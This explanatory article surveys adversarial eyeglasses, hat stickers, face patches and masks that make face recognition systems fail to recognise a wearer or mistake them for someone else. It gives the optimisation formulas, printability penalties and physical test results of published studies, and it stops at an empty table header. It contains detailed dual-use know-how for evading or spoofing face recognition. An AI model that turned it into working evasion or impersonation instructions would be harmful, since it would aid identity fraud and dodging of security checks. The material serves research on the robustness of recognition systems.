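# Adversarial eyeglasses, hats and patches against face recognition

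## How face recognition decides, and what an attacker tries to change

Adversarial eyeglasses, hats and patches are wearable objects with a printed pattern that makes a face recognition system fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for somebody else. Unlike a balaclava, they leave most of the face visible, and a bystander notices only loud spectacle frames or a sticker on a cap. The attack works because the output of neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind current face recognition, can change sharply in response to patterns that look like meaningless colour to a person. An attacker can find these patterns by computation.

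In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described one of the first objects of this kind, a pair of printed eyeglass frames, in *Accessorize to a Crime*. Komkov and Petiushko described a sticker for a hat in *AdvHat* (2019), and researchers were still publishing new patches in 2026. Face recognition has meanwhile become common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use it every day, mostly to unlock phones and banking apps, and reports that a tenth of US police departments use it.

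### From camera image to match

Face recognition does one of two jobs. In verification, a system compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport photo. In identification, it compares one image with a gallery of images, such as a police force's mugshots, and returns one match, several candidates or none.

A detector first has to find the face in the picture. Software then aligns the face, rotating and scaling the image until the features sit in standard positions, and cuts out a small square. The networks in the 2016 eyeglasses study took squares of 224 by 224 pixels. Deng, Guo and colleagues introduced ArcFace, a training method and a family of widely used models, in the paper *ArcFace*. It locates five points on the face and cuts a square of only 112 by 112 pixels. The recognition network receives only this square,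 so a printed pattern matters only as far as it shows up there.

What the network computes next depends on its type. Sharif and colleagues attacked classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of people. One of their networks covered 2,622 celebrities, another covered ten people and the last 143. For each person c on a list of N, a classifier computes a raw score z(c), and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

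p(c) = e^z(c) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(N))

The system picks the person on its list with the highest probability. A stranger therefore also gets a name from the list, unless the operator sets a minimum probability. Adding someone to the list requires more training. Sharif and colleagues used about 40 photos per person to train their two smaller networks on new faces.

That is impractical for a border gate, which has to recognise people who were never in the training data. Systems like ArcFace instead turn each face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in ArcFace) computed so that images of the same person lie close together. Training still uses a classifier over a long list of people. But before scoring each training image, the method adds a fixed angle, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the image's embedding and the centre of the right person's class. This lowers the right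 person's score, and the network can compensate only by packing each person's images tightly together. After training, Deng and colleagues discard the classification layer and keep the part that produces embeddings. An operator can then enrol a new person by storing the embedding of a photo.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

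The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the score. Embeddings score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During ArcFace's training, the angle between a face's embedding and its own class centre fell from around 90 degrees to around 30, so their cosine similarity rose from about 0 to about 0.87.

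In the last step, the system compares the similarity with a threshold set by the operator and accepts the match if the similarity is higher. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more legitimate users. On their ten-person classifier, Sharif and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.85 prevented all false acceptances while still accepting 92.31% of genuine attempts. On the 143-person network, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 92.01% of genuine attempts and 0.4% of false ones, and reducing false acceptances to zero cut genuine acceptances to 41.42%. *AdvHat* reports that ArcFace's threshold on one standard test rises from 0.328 to 0.823 as the tolerated rate of false acceptances falls from one in ten to one in a thousand.

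The best systems do far better than that on good photographs. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the leading system on 30 March 2026 missed one in 500 true matches between mugshots, at a threshold that let through one false match in a million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the people in these tests are not trying to cause errors.

### Dodging and impersonation

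An attacker may use a pattern for dodging, which means making the system fail to recognise the wearer as themselves, or for impersonation, which means making it recognise the wearer as one chosen other person. *AdvHat* uses the general terms "untargeted" for dodging and "targeted" for impersonation, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still sorts attacks on face recognition by these goals.

Suppose a system has a match threshold of 0.40, and a woman without any disguise scores 0.70 against her own stored photo. To dodge, she needs a pattern that brings that score below 0.40. To impersonate a colleague, she needs one that raises her score against the colleague's photo from perhaps 0.05 to above 0.40. A pattern could achieve one goal without the other. If it raised her score against the colleague's photo to 0.45 but left her score against her own photo at 0.50, the system would match her to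 both.

Raising the threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. If the operator raises it to 0.60, the woman needs to lower her score by only a little over 0.10 to dodge, but impersonating her colleague becomes much harder. An attack's success rate against an embedding system therefore means little without the threshold. ArcFace's thresholds range from 0.328 to 0.823, so a score of 0.5 would count as a successful dodge for a strict operator and a failed one for a lax operator.

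Against a classifier without a threshold, dodging succeeds when any name on the list other than the wearer's scores highest. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to take smaller changes than impersonation, since any wrong answer will do. They dealt separately with attacks that stop the detector from finding a face, in which case the recognition network never runs.

### Adversarial examples

Both attacks descend from a discovery about image recognition in general. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they sought the change r that would

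minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r still a valid colour value. They succeeded on every network and every sample they tried. In one set of pictures, chosen at random, the altered images looked the same as the originals to a human eye, and the network labelled all of them "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

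Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the largely linear way networks combine their inputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. Each shift is invisible, but a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 inputs, and the shifts all push the sum in the same direction, so their effects add up. Theorists have continued to study this weakness, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

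To find the right direction, attackers borrow the procedure that trains networks. In training, gradient descent works out how the error would change with each of the network's weights, then nudges every weight a little way downhill. An attacker leaves the weights alone and nudges the pixels:

r ← r − α ∇L(x + r)

Here L is the quantity to reduce, ∇L is its slope with respect to each pixel, and α is the step size. For dodging an embedding system, L can be the cosine similarity between the altered face and the wearer's stored photo. For impersonation, L is the negative of the similarity to the target's photo, so reducing L raises the similarity. The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best possible pattern, but it usually finds one that works. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single step can suffice if it moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the slope's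 sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated that step many times, moving each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step and keeping it within a set distance of its original value.

### What the attacker has access to

Computing ∇L requires the network's structure and weights. An attack with full access to both is a white-box attack. According to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning (2025), this strong assumption is mainly used to test a system against the worst case. The assumption is more realistic for face recognition than it may sound, because anyone can download ArcFace models.

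A black-box attack doesn't need that access. If the system returns a similarity or confidence score, the attacker can make small changes and keep those that move the score in the right direction. The method in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) builds a greyscale forehead patch this way, using only the output scores of an ArcFace model. Some systems return only a verdict, so the attacker has to test inputs near the point where the verdict changes. According to NIST, recent techniques often need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is practical against an online service but not at a guarded door.

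The alternative is to send no queries at all. The attacker computes a pattern on a different model, one they have full access to, and hopes that it also works on the real target. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues noticed it from the start, when many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different images. Among six small models that recognised handwritten digits, examples made for one model caused errors in another between 2% and 87% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the same linear behaviour, which models share across designs and training sets. An attacker who relies on transfer still can't inspect the target to check how closely the substitute resembles it.

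### From a photo file to a face

All of this assumes an attacker who can edit the image before the network receives it, such as somebody who uploads an altered holiday photo. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that most privacy work has dealt with digital images of this sort. Somebody who walks past a camera controls how they look, but the camera and its software produce the file. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), the lens, sensor noise, white balance and image compression all come between the face and the network. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) adds autofocus and the undisclosed preprocessing of commercial products, and criticizes researchers for still often testing attacks in purely digital set-ups.

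When Sharif and colleagues let their program alter any pixel of the face in a digital photo, the attack succeeded every time, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. When they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the printing and scanning alone introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times as much. They state no unit for either figure but compare the two directly. They concluded that even a wearer who could reproduce the subtle changes on their skin would be unlikely to fool the system.

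The comparison is telling but not conclusive, because an error can be large without undoing a change that points in a particular direction. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images of everyday objects on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the network, although they had taken no special care to make the images survive this process. But their changes were stronger, at up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, and they photographed flat sheets of paper roughly head-on in normal indoor light. A face turns and changes expression, and, more basically, nobody can repaint their own skin pixel by pixel.

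Physical attacks therefore reverse the bargain. Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel by a little; the eyeglass frames change only about 6.5% of the pixels, but by as much as the attacker likes. If M is a map with the value 1 where the object covers the face and 0 everywhere else, and p is the printed pattern, the network receives

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

and gradient descent may adjust p alone. Strong colours over a small area stand a better chance against printer error than faint ones spread over the whole face.

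A printed pattern cannot change, so it also has to work across variations in the wearer's pose, the lighting and the distance to the camera. The standard method for this is expectation over transformation. At each step, the program applies random shifts, rotations and brightness changes to the picture and improves the pattern's average result over all of them. In symbols, the attacker looks for the p that minimises the average of L(g(x′)) over many random transformations g. This prepares the pattern only for the variation the attacker included, so a pattern tuned under office lighting may fail in the street.

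People can also see the object. Wei and colleagues count conspicuousness among the main constraints on anything worn in public, since a pattern that defeats the camera is of little use if it draws a guard's attention. Sharif and colleagues chose eyeglasses partly because they are common enough not to stand out. If the system fails to recognise the wearer, the wearer can plausibly blame a system error.

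## Printed eyeglass frames

The eyeglasses that Sharif and colleagues presented in October 2016 became the standard example of a physical attack on face recognition. Wei and colleagues treat them as the basis for later wearable attacks. *FACESEC* (2021), which compares the robustness of five public face recognition systems, uses them as its representative physical attack.

The method is white-box. A program draws thick-rimmed frames in a solid colour, such as yellow, on a digital photo of the wearer, then recolours only the frames using up to 300 steps of gradient descent. The attacker prints the finished pattern, cuts it out and sticks it to a real pair of glasses.

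### How the program chooses the colours

Write x + r for a photo x with frames of pattern r drawn on it. The program measures how far the network is from naming a person c by

loss(x + r, c) = −log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the network gives to c. If that probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; if it is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. For impersonation, the program lowers the loss for the target. For dodging, it raises the loss for the wearer.

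To find one pattern that works in many poses, the program adds up the loss over 30 to 50 photos of the wearer. At each step it also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, which is a simple form of expectation over transformation.

That still leaves the camera and the printer. Cameras are unlikely to capture extreme contrasts between adjacent pixels accurately, so the program adds a penalty called total variation (TV):

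TV(r) = Σ √( (r[i,j] − r[i+1,j])² + (r[i,j] − r[i,j+1])² )

The sum compares each pixel in the pattern with two of its neighbours. A pixel that differs from them by 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5 to the total, while a pixel in an even patch of colour adds nothing. Smooth patches also look more like something a person might choose to wear.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the attacker's printer can't reproduce. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette of evenly spaced colours, photographed it, and so obtained more than 10,000 colours that their printer could produce. To save computing time they boiled these down to a set P of 30. A pixel of colour q then scores the product of its distances to all of them:

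NPS(q) = ∏ |q − p|, over every p in P

The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose a printer can produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.6. A pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and a pixel of 0.95 scores 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26. Gradient descent therefore pushes the brighter pixel back towards the printable range. A pixel that matches either grey exactly scores zero.

The product shrinks as the list of printable colours grows. For example, thirty distances of 0.5 multiply to about one billionth. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a version without this problem, the squared distance to the nearest printable colour, which is 0.01 and 0.12 for the two pixels in the example.

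For impersonating a target t, the program looks for the pattern r that minimises

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over the photos x in X. For dodging, the first term becomes the negative of the loss for the wearer. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ determine how much success the attacker gives up for smoothness and printability. Sharif and colleagues set them to 0.15 and 0.25, values that worked in practice. They could not try many others, because one step with about 30 photos took 53 seconds on a laptop and a full run more than four hours.

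Even printable colours come out of the printer slightly wrong, so the researchers recorded the colour the printer produced for each colour they requested. Before printing, they replaced each colour in the pattern with the one whose printed result was closest to it.

Both penalties are still used, for example against object detectors in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025). However, they restrict the pattern, which leaves the attacker fewer options. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes printed patches meant to make a driving system detect a stop sign. The system's confidence stayed below the threshold of 0.5, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of colours that the NPS allowed.

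### The test on three wearers

On digital photos, the frames let every simulated attacker dodge all three networks in the study. Impersonation also succeeded every time on the networks trained to recognize 10 and 143 people, and in 91.67% of attempts on the one trained to recognize 2,622. Sharif and colleagues suspect that with so many people to distinguish, other identities lie between the attacker and the target.

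For the physical test, Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the glasses themselves. They used the two smaller networks, which they had trained to recognise all three. Each stood a fixed distance from a camera in a room without exterior windows, keeping a neutral expression and changing pose slightly. They took 30 to 50 photos per session. They printed the frames on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, for about $0.22 a pair.

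The table gives the share of photos in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the target's probability also exceeds the operator's threshold, which is 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

| People known to the network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
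| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging almost always worked. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom, and not in an obvious way. Bauer, a 41-year-old man, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich far more often than Sharif passed for Clive Owen. Sharif and colleagues point out that success in one photo out of six might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. But that holds only if the recognition system has no confidence threshold, because with one, neither of the two weak impersonations succeeded in any photo.

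Frames of the normal size did not hide Sharif from the smaller network in any photo. Larger frames, which covered 10% of the image instead of the usual 6.5%, hid him in 80% of photos. He also needed the larger frames to impersonate Clive Owen. The researchers guess that this was because he was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photos, so the network had come to associate glasses with him. If so, Bhagavatula's 88% success at impersonating Sharif may be partly due to wearing glasses at all, and not only to the pattern. The experiment can't settle this, because the comparison photos showed the wearers without the frames.

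### Letting a network design the frames

The 2016 program contains no information about what glasses normally look like. It controls appearance only by favoring smooth patterns, and the group found that these still looked odd to people. They also tried symmetrical and repetitive patterns, which didn't help much. In a 2018 preprint, they proposed learning what glasses look like from examples. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) call this method adversarial generative nets in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*.

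The method extends the generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns 25 random numbers into an image of an eyeglass pattern. A discriminator learns to tell these images from real designs, while the generator learns to produce designs that the discriminator classifies as real. The researchers add the face recognition network, with its weights frozen, and also train the generator to fool it.

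The real designs came from image searches for eyeglasses. The searches returned 26,520 pictures, many showing cups, vases or company logos, and a filter reduced these to 8,340 clean pictures of glasses. Software transferred the colours and textures of each pair to one fixed frame shape and shifted the colours into the printer's range. Since the generator learns from printable designs, the method has no separate NPS term. The researchers first trained the generator on these designs until it produced convincing glasses, then trained it to fool the recogniser.

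In this second phase, every update to the generator mixes two directions:

g = κ · g_real + (1 − κ) · g_fool

The direction g_real makes the discriminator more likely to classify the design as real, and g_fool makes the recogniser more likely to err. The program first scales them to equal length so that neither dominates. The researchers chose κ = 0.25, which gives three quarters of the weight to the attack. They stopped training once the attack worked, or after one pass through the designs if it hadn't, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

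The researchers paid more attention to pose and lighting than in 2016. The wearer put on 3D-printed frames with green dots at known positions and moved their head while the camera took 45 photos. The program used the dots to calculate how the frames sat in each photo and drew its patterns at the same angle. For lighting, the researchers measured how the printed colours changed between dim and bright light and fitted a formula to the changes. The program could then show the recogniser each pattern as it would appear under different lighting.

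### Physical results of the generated frames

The same three people wore the new frames, again in a windowless room and at a fixed distance from the camera. This time they moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, and the researchers tested about 75 video images per attack. The attacks targeted four networks. Two were built on the network from the 2016 study, and two on OpenFace, a much smaller model designed for phones. One network of each type was trained to recognize 10 people, and the other 143.

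They also accounted for ordinary glasses by training the networks on extra photos with non-adversarial frames drawn in. After this training, such frames let people dodge recognition in 3% to 22% of digital trials, depending on the network, and led to impersonation in at most about 1%.

The generated frames achieved dodging in 97% of images on average, against 67% for frames made by the 2016 method. Nearly all of the gain came from one wearer, Sharif. The older frames never hid him from three of the four networks and averaged 9% across all four, while the generated frames averaged 95%. For Bauer and Bhagavatula, the average rose from 95% to 99%.

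For impersonation, the paper reports an average success rate of 70%, compared with 31% for the older method, although its twelve individual results average 68%. The rate for Bauer and Bhagavatula also rose here, from 46% to 67%. Results again varied widely, from 3% of images when Bhagavatula impersonated Daniel Radcliffe to 100% when she impersonated Brad Pitt.

These averages leave out failed impersonations, after which the researchers picked another target at random. Most failed because the pattern contained near-black or near-white colours that the printer couldn't reproduce. The researchers tried up to four targets for each impersonation, and 22 in all for the twelve they reported. The older method's results cover only the targets that remained, which favours the newer method. An attacker who needs to impersonate a specific person also couldn't switch targets. With the operator's threshold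 in place, the average for the generated frames falls to 37%, and four of the twelve impersonations never succeeded.

In a second round, the researchers varied the brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop while the wearer's head stayed still. Dodging succeeded in 96% of images and impersonation in 61%. When they left the lighting formula out of the training, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, though with so few trials the difference was only marginally significant.

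In a statistical model of all the physical trials, turning the head 10 degrees to the side, or tilting it that far up or down, roughly halved the odds of success against the networks from the 2016 study. On OpenFace, tilting the head up or down raised the odds, which the paper doesn't explain. The odds for the least printable frames were about a third of those for the most printable ones, other things being equal. This supports the reasoning behind the NPS, even if it limits the range of colours.

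### One set of frames for many people

Each of the frames described so far was tailored to one wearer. Sharif and colleagues also trained generators on photos of 100 people from the 143-person gallery, in groups of ten similar faces, and tested the resulting glasses on the rest. With a choice of ten pairs, 92% of these people could dodge the larger of the two networks from the 2016 line, and 94% could dodge its OpenFace counterpart. More than half could still dodge recognition when the training used only five people and they had five pairs to choose from.

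This test was digital, because a physical one would have needed more volunteers than the researchers could manage. It counted as a success for a given person if at least one of the ten pairs worked, but that person would still have to find out which. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the ten pairs from 100 candidates by how many people they hid in the same photos used to measure the success rate.

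### Do the frames look real?

The researchers tested whether the designs would pass for real ones in an online study of 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 15 designs based on real glasses and 15 attack designs, and judged whether a person or an algorithm had made each one. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 47% of those generated by the newer method and 31% of those made digitally by the 2016 method. Among patterns made for printing, they judged 45% of the newer method's designs to be real, compared with 34% of the 2016 method's.

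Limiting how far the older method could change each pixel did not improve it. When Sharif and colleagues tried this, participants judged only 30% of the resulting frames to be real, and a still tighter limit reduced the success rate of digital impersonation to 13% or less. Learning from real designs produced more realistic frames and more successful attacks, but participants judged only 38% of the frames meant for many wearers to be real. The share judged real also dropped when the generator had to fool an added attack detector.

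The study shows that the newer designs look more ordinary than the older ones, but it does not estimate how often people would notice them in use. Participants judged flat pictures of frames, all of the same shape, and knew that an algorithm had generated some of them. A guard would see the glasses on a face for a few seconds and have no particular reason to suspect that an algorithm had designed them.

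### Larger tests and newer models

Both physical studies tested the frames on the same three people, all co-authors of the papers. Later studies of other disguises used more wearers. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* tested a forehead patch on ten people, and *Adversarial Camouflage* tested face paint on 20. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, had 39 people walk towards a camera in patterned snoods, goggles and light-emitting hats and glasses. They note that tests with people wearing a disguise are rare, and they criticise the eyeglasses study, among others, for its fixed positions and controlled lighting. None of these three later studies tested the printed frames, so very few people have worn them in published trials.

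The galleries were small too. The physical tests left out the 2,622-person network because it had not been trained to recognise the three wearers. A larger gallery should make dodging easier, since the system has more wrong names to choose from, and make it harder to impersonate a particular person. The digital results are consistent with the effect on impersonation. The generated frames succeeded in every impersonation attempt against the 10-person networks, but in only 88% to 90% of attempts against the 143-person ones. Any estimate for a police force's galleries would be guesswork.

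Embedding models such as ArcFace have since replaced these networks, and changing the list of names is not enough to fool them. *On adversarial patches* (2019) describes an eyeglass-shaped patch for impersonation against an ArcFace model. The cosine similarity to the target reached 0.65 on the photos used to compute the patch, but only 0.36 on test photos. The lower score would just pass the most lenient ArcFace threshold reported in *AdvHat*, 0.328, and fail the stricter ones.

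*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) argues that earlier eyeglass attacks treat the print as a rigid sheet, which is inaccurate when the wearer doesn't face the camera. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, Yang (2022) computed glasses on a three-dimensional model of the face and had people wear them in front of CosFace, an embedding model similar to ArcFace. The glasses succeeded in 65% of trials when the wearer's head tilted up and down, 69% when it turned sideways and 72% when the lighting changed. An earlier type of patch succeeded in 42%, 54% and 58% of the same trials.

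## Stickers on hats and foreheads, and whether they work on other models

In 2019, Komkov and Petiushko replaced eyeglass frames, which are fiddly to cut out, with a colour-printed paper rectangle on the front of a hat. *AdvHat* describes a white-box dodging attack on a 100-layer ArcFace network. The attack requires a different sticker for each wearer.

### Computing the hat sticker

A flat sticker curves when someone presses it onto a hat, so the program first bends its digital copy. It moves every point onto a parabolic cylinder,

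z = a · x²

where x is the sideways distance from the middle of the sticker, z is how far the paper curves back, and a sets the sharpness of the bend. Paper doesn't stretch, so distances along the curve must equal those on the flat sheet. A point that ends up at sideways distance u therefore started at the flat distance

s(u) = ∫₀ᵘ √(1 + 4a²t²) dt

With a = 0.5, for example, a point 1.15 units from the middle of the flat sticker ends up 1 unit to the side and 0.5 units back. The program then tilts the curved sticker to match the slope of the hat. The program varies the bend and the tilt a little during the computation, since nobody can measure them exactly.

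Next, the program projects the sticker, an image of 400 by 900 pixels, onto a 600 by 600 photo of the wearer in the hat. It then aligns the face and shrinks the picture to the 112 by 112 pixels that ArcFace takes as input. Adding the sticker before shrinking matters because shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, including those on either side of the sticker's edge. A sticker pasted straight onto the small picture would have edges that a real camera never produces.

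The program then reduces

L = cos(e_x, e_a) + 0.0001 · TV

where e_x is the embedding of the picture with the sticker and e_a is that of a plain photo of the wearer. The weight on total variation looks negligible, but TV is a sum over 360,000 pixels. If each pixel contributes 0.01, the penalty comes to 0.36, which is as large as many cosine similarities. The researchers left out the non-printability score because it made no difference in their experiments.

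To lower L, the program averages the slope over a batch of slightly different projections and takes steps with momentum:

g ← μ · g + ∇L
p ← p − α · sign(g)

The running total g carries over part of the earlier slopes, so a single unusual batch has less effect on the sticker p. The first stage uses steps of 5 brightness levels out of 255 and μ = 0.9, which gives g a memory of roughly ten steps. Once progress stalls, a second stage uses steps of one level and μ = 0.995, which extends the memory to roughly 200 steps.

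### Low on the brow

The researchers tried the sticker at several heights in digital photos, and lower positions worked better. When they let gradient descent change the sticker's position as well as its colours, it always moved the sticker down towards the eyes, as far as they allowed. They therefore had people pull the hat right down.

The finished stickers often seem to show a pair of raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko cite research that people rely on eyebrows more than any other feature to recognise a face, and suggest that the network does too. In their explanation, the program draws the most informative feature it can, and the eyebrows look raised because the sticker has to stay above the eyes. They did not test this idea, which they could have done by blanking out the eyebrows. Two later forehead patches also worked best close to the eyebrows, which supports the part about position,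 although Petiushko co-wrote the papers on both.

### The hat test

Ten people took part, four female and six male, aged 5 to 36. Each sat for four photos, all from the front and in even light: one plain, one in the hat, one in the hat with a blank white sticker, and one in the hat with the printed adversarial sticker.

In most cases, adding the sticker to the hat lowered the similarity to the wearer's plain photo by more than 0.5. The two smaller drops were for the two children under ten, whose similarity was already lower with the hat alone. With the sticker, only one person scored above 0.2. For nearly everyone, at least one of 1,000 strangers from a public photo collection scored higher than the wearer's own identity, although the program was not designed to cause this.

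The researchers gave no success rate, because it depends on the threshold the operator sets. But nine of the ten scored no more than 0.2, so they would have avoided recognition even at ArcFace's most lenient threshold, 0.328.

The test didn't use a non-adversarial sticker as a control. It compared the adversarial sticker with the hat alone, and used a white sticker only to measure how a sticker sat on each person's hat. The missing control matters less than it would for a patch on bare skin, because a sticker on a hat hides no more of the face than the hat does. But the test didn't measure how much a sticker with random colours would lower the score.

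The researchers photographed four of the ten people again in the same stickers under 11 conditions, eight with the head tilted or turned and three with different lighting. Similarity scores rose, but the stickers still worked. The scores stayed below 0.2 when the head leaned forward and rose as it tilted back and less of the sticker faced the camera. The researchers called this test set "crucially small".

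### Grey patches and a fabric mask

*On adversarial patches*, also from 2019, attacks the same ArcFace model with patches on the face itself. It avoids having to print accurate colours by using only shades of grey. To find out how a patch bends on a particular face, the attacker wears a printed chessboard, photographs it and marks the corners of its squares. A program then fits the patch to the photo square by square, so it needs no formula for the shape of a forehead or nose.

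Two of the researchers wore the patches and tried impersonation. When printed, a 14 by 5 centimetre forehead patch raised the wearer's similarity to the target from below 0.30 to 0.39, while their similarity to themselves was 0.32. At ArcFace's most lenient threshold, the system would narrowly accept the wearer as the target and narrowly fail to recognise them as themselves. At a stricter threshold, it would match them to neither. The forehead patch was tested on only three photos, so even this result is tentative. A patch on the nose could work digitally if it was large enough, but failed when printed.

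Each of these patterns was made for one person. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) computed a single pattern for everyone and printed it on a fabric face mask, which attracted little notice during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their program reconstructs the three-dimensional shape of the face in each photo, drapes the mask over it, and adjusts the pattern to lower the average similarity across 500 photos of 100 people. In digital tests on other people, the shared pattern lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Masks made for a single person lowered it only about 0.1 further.

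The physical test was also much better controlled than the one for the hat. Thirty people each walked along a corridor towards a security camera seven times, once without a mask and once in each of six masks. The table gives the share of frames with a detected face in which ArcFace recognised the walker, at a threshold of 0.38.

| Mask | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| Random colours | 54.76% |
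| Plain blue | 53.04% |
| Lower half of a man's face | 30.85% |
| Lower half of a woman's face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial, on fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial, on paper | 4.61% |

Random colours worked no better than a plain mask, which makes it less likely that the hat stickers worked because they were colourful. A picture of somebody else's mouth and chin had about half the effect of the optimised pattern. The optimised pattern resembles a male face, even when the program computed it only from photos of women.

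Zolfi and colleagues also counted how often a surveillance system would raise an alert if it first had to recognise someone in seven of ten consecutive frames. The fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 people from such a system, and no control mask hid more than five.

### How much carries over

The attacker in these tests had a copy of the target model. *AdvHat* also reports a transfer test of the same photos on several other downloadable models with different designs and training data. The stickers lowered similarity on these models too, but by less than on the original ArcFace model. The results chart shows the drops in similarity without thresholds, so readers can't tell how many wearers the other models would have failed to recognise.

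The masks transferred best between similar networks. A pattern computed on a 100-layer ArcFace network reduced the average similarity to 0.17 on a 50-layer version and 0.18 on a 34-layer one, but only to 0.28 on an 18-layer one. A pattern computed on MagFace, a related training method, gave a similarity of 0.07 on MagFace itself and 0.26 on ArcFace. Computing the pattern on all the models at once made it slightly less effective on each one, but it worked across the whole set. In the corridor videos, the masks worked about as well on models they had not been computed for, but all of these were closely related to the original.

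Tests of the generated eyeglasses had already shown that attacks can transfer much better in one direction than in the other. Frames that let people dodge one type of network were tested on another type. The two types were OpenFace and VGG, which was used in the 2016 study. In digital tests, dodging carried over from VGG to OpenFace in 63% of cases with the 10-person networks and 88% with the 143-person ones, but from OpenFace to VGG in only 10% and 12%. The gap was smaller with printed frames, at 44–52% from VGG to OpenFace and 20–28% from OpenFace to VGG.

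An obvious explanation is that OpenFace was easier to fool. Even ordinary frames hid people from its two networks more often than from the two VGG ones, and the larger OpenFace network got about one in seven unaltered photos wrong. A high transfer rate can therefore reflect a weak target as much as a strong pattern.

### GaP: a forehead patch built from scores

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (September 2025) describes a forehead patch called GaP, short for Gaussian Patch. The attacker designs the patch using an ArcFace model's similarity scores and never queries the final target, so the attack again depends on whether the patch works on other models.

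The program starts with a blank rectangle. It generates 32 random blobs, soft-edged ovals that differ in brightness, position, size and angle, and tries adding each one to the patch. For each candidate, it uses ArcFace to measure the similarity between photos of the same person with and without the patch. It keeps the blob that gives the lowest total similarity, then generates another 32. Because an early choice can prevent later improvement, the program goes back to a blank patch at regular intervals and saves the best result so far. It designs only one half of the patch and mirrors it. The paper gives the total as about 10,000 queries in one place and 20,000 in another, or roughly 300 to 600 rounds.

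Allowing colour reduced the digital success rate on ArcFace from 80.7% to 70.1%, and dropping the symmetry reduced it to 65.4%. This is probably because the random search covers a smaller set of patterns more thoroughly. The researchers suspect that colour variation affects the network less than brightness does, but that alone wouldn't explain the lower rate with colour. Every grey patch is also a possible colour patch, so the best colour patch can't be worse than the best grey one.

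The researchers compared GaP with two controls. One was a rectangle, which the paper describes as grey in one place and as random noise in another. The other was a piece of another person's forehead. The table shows how often each pattern pushed the similarity below the model's threshold in digital tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard photo collection.

| Pattern | ArcFace (used to build GaP) | FaceNet (unseen) | SphereFace (unseen) |
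|---|---|---|---|
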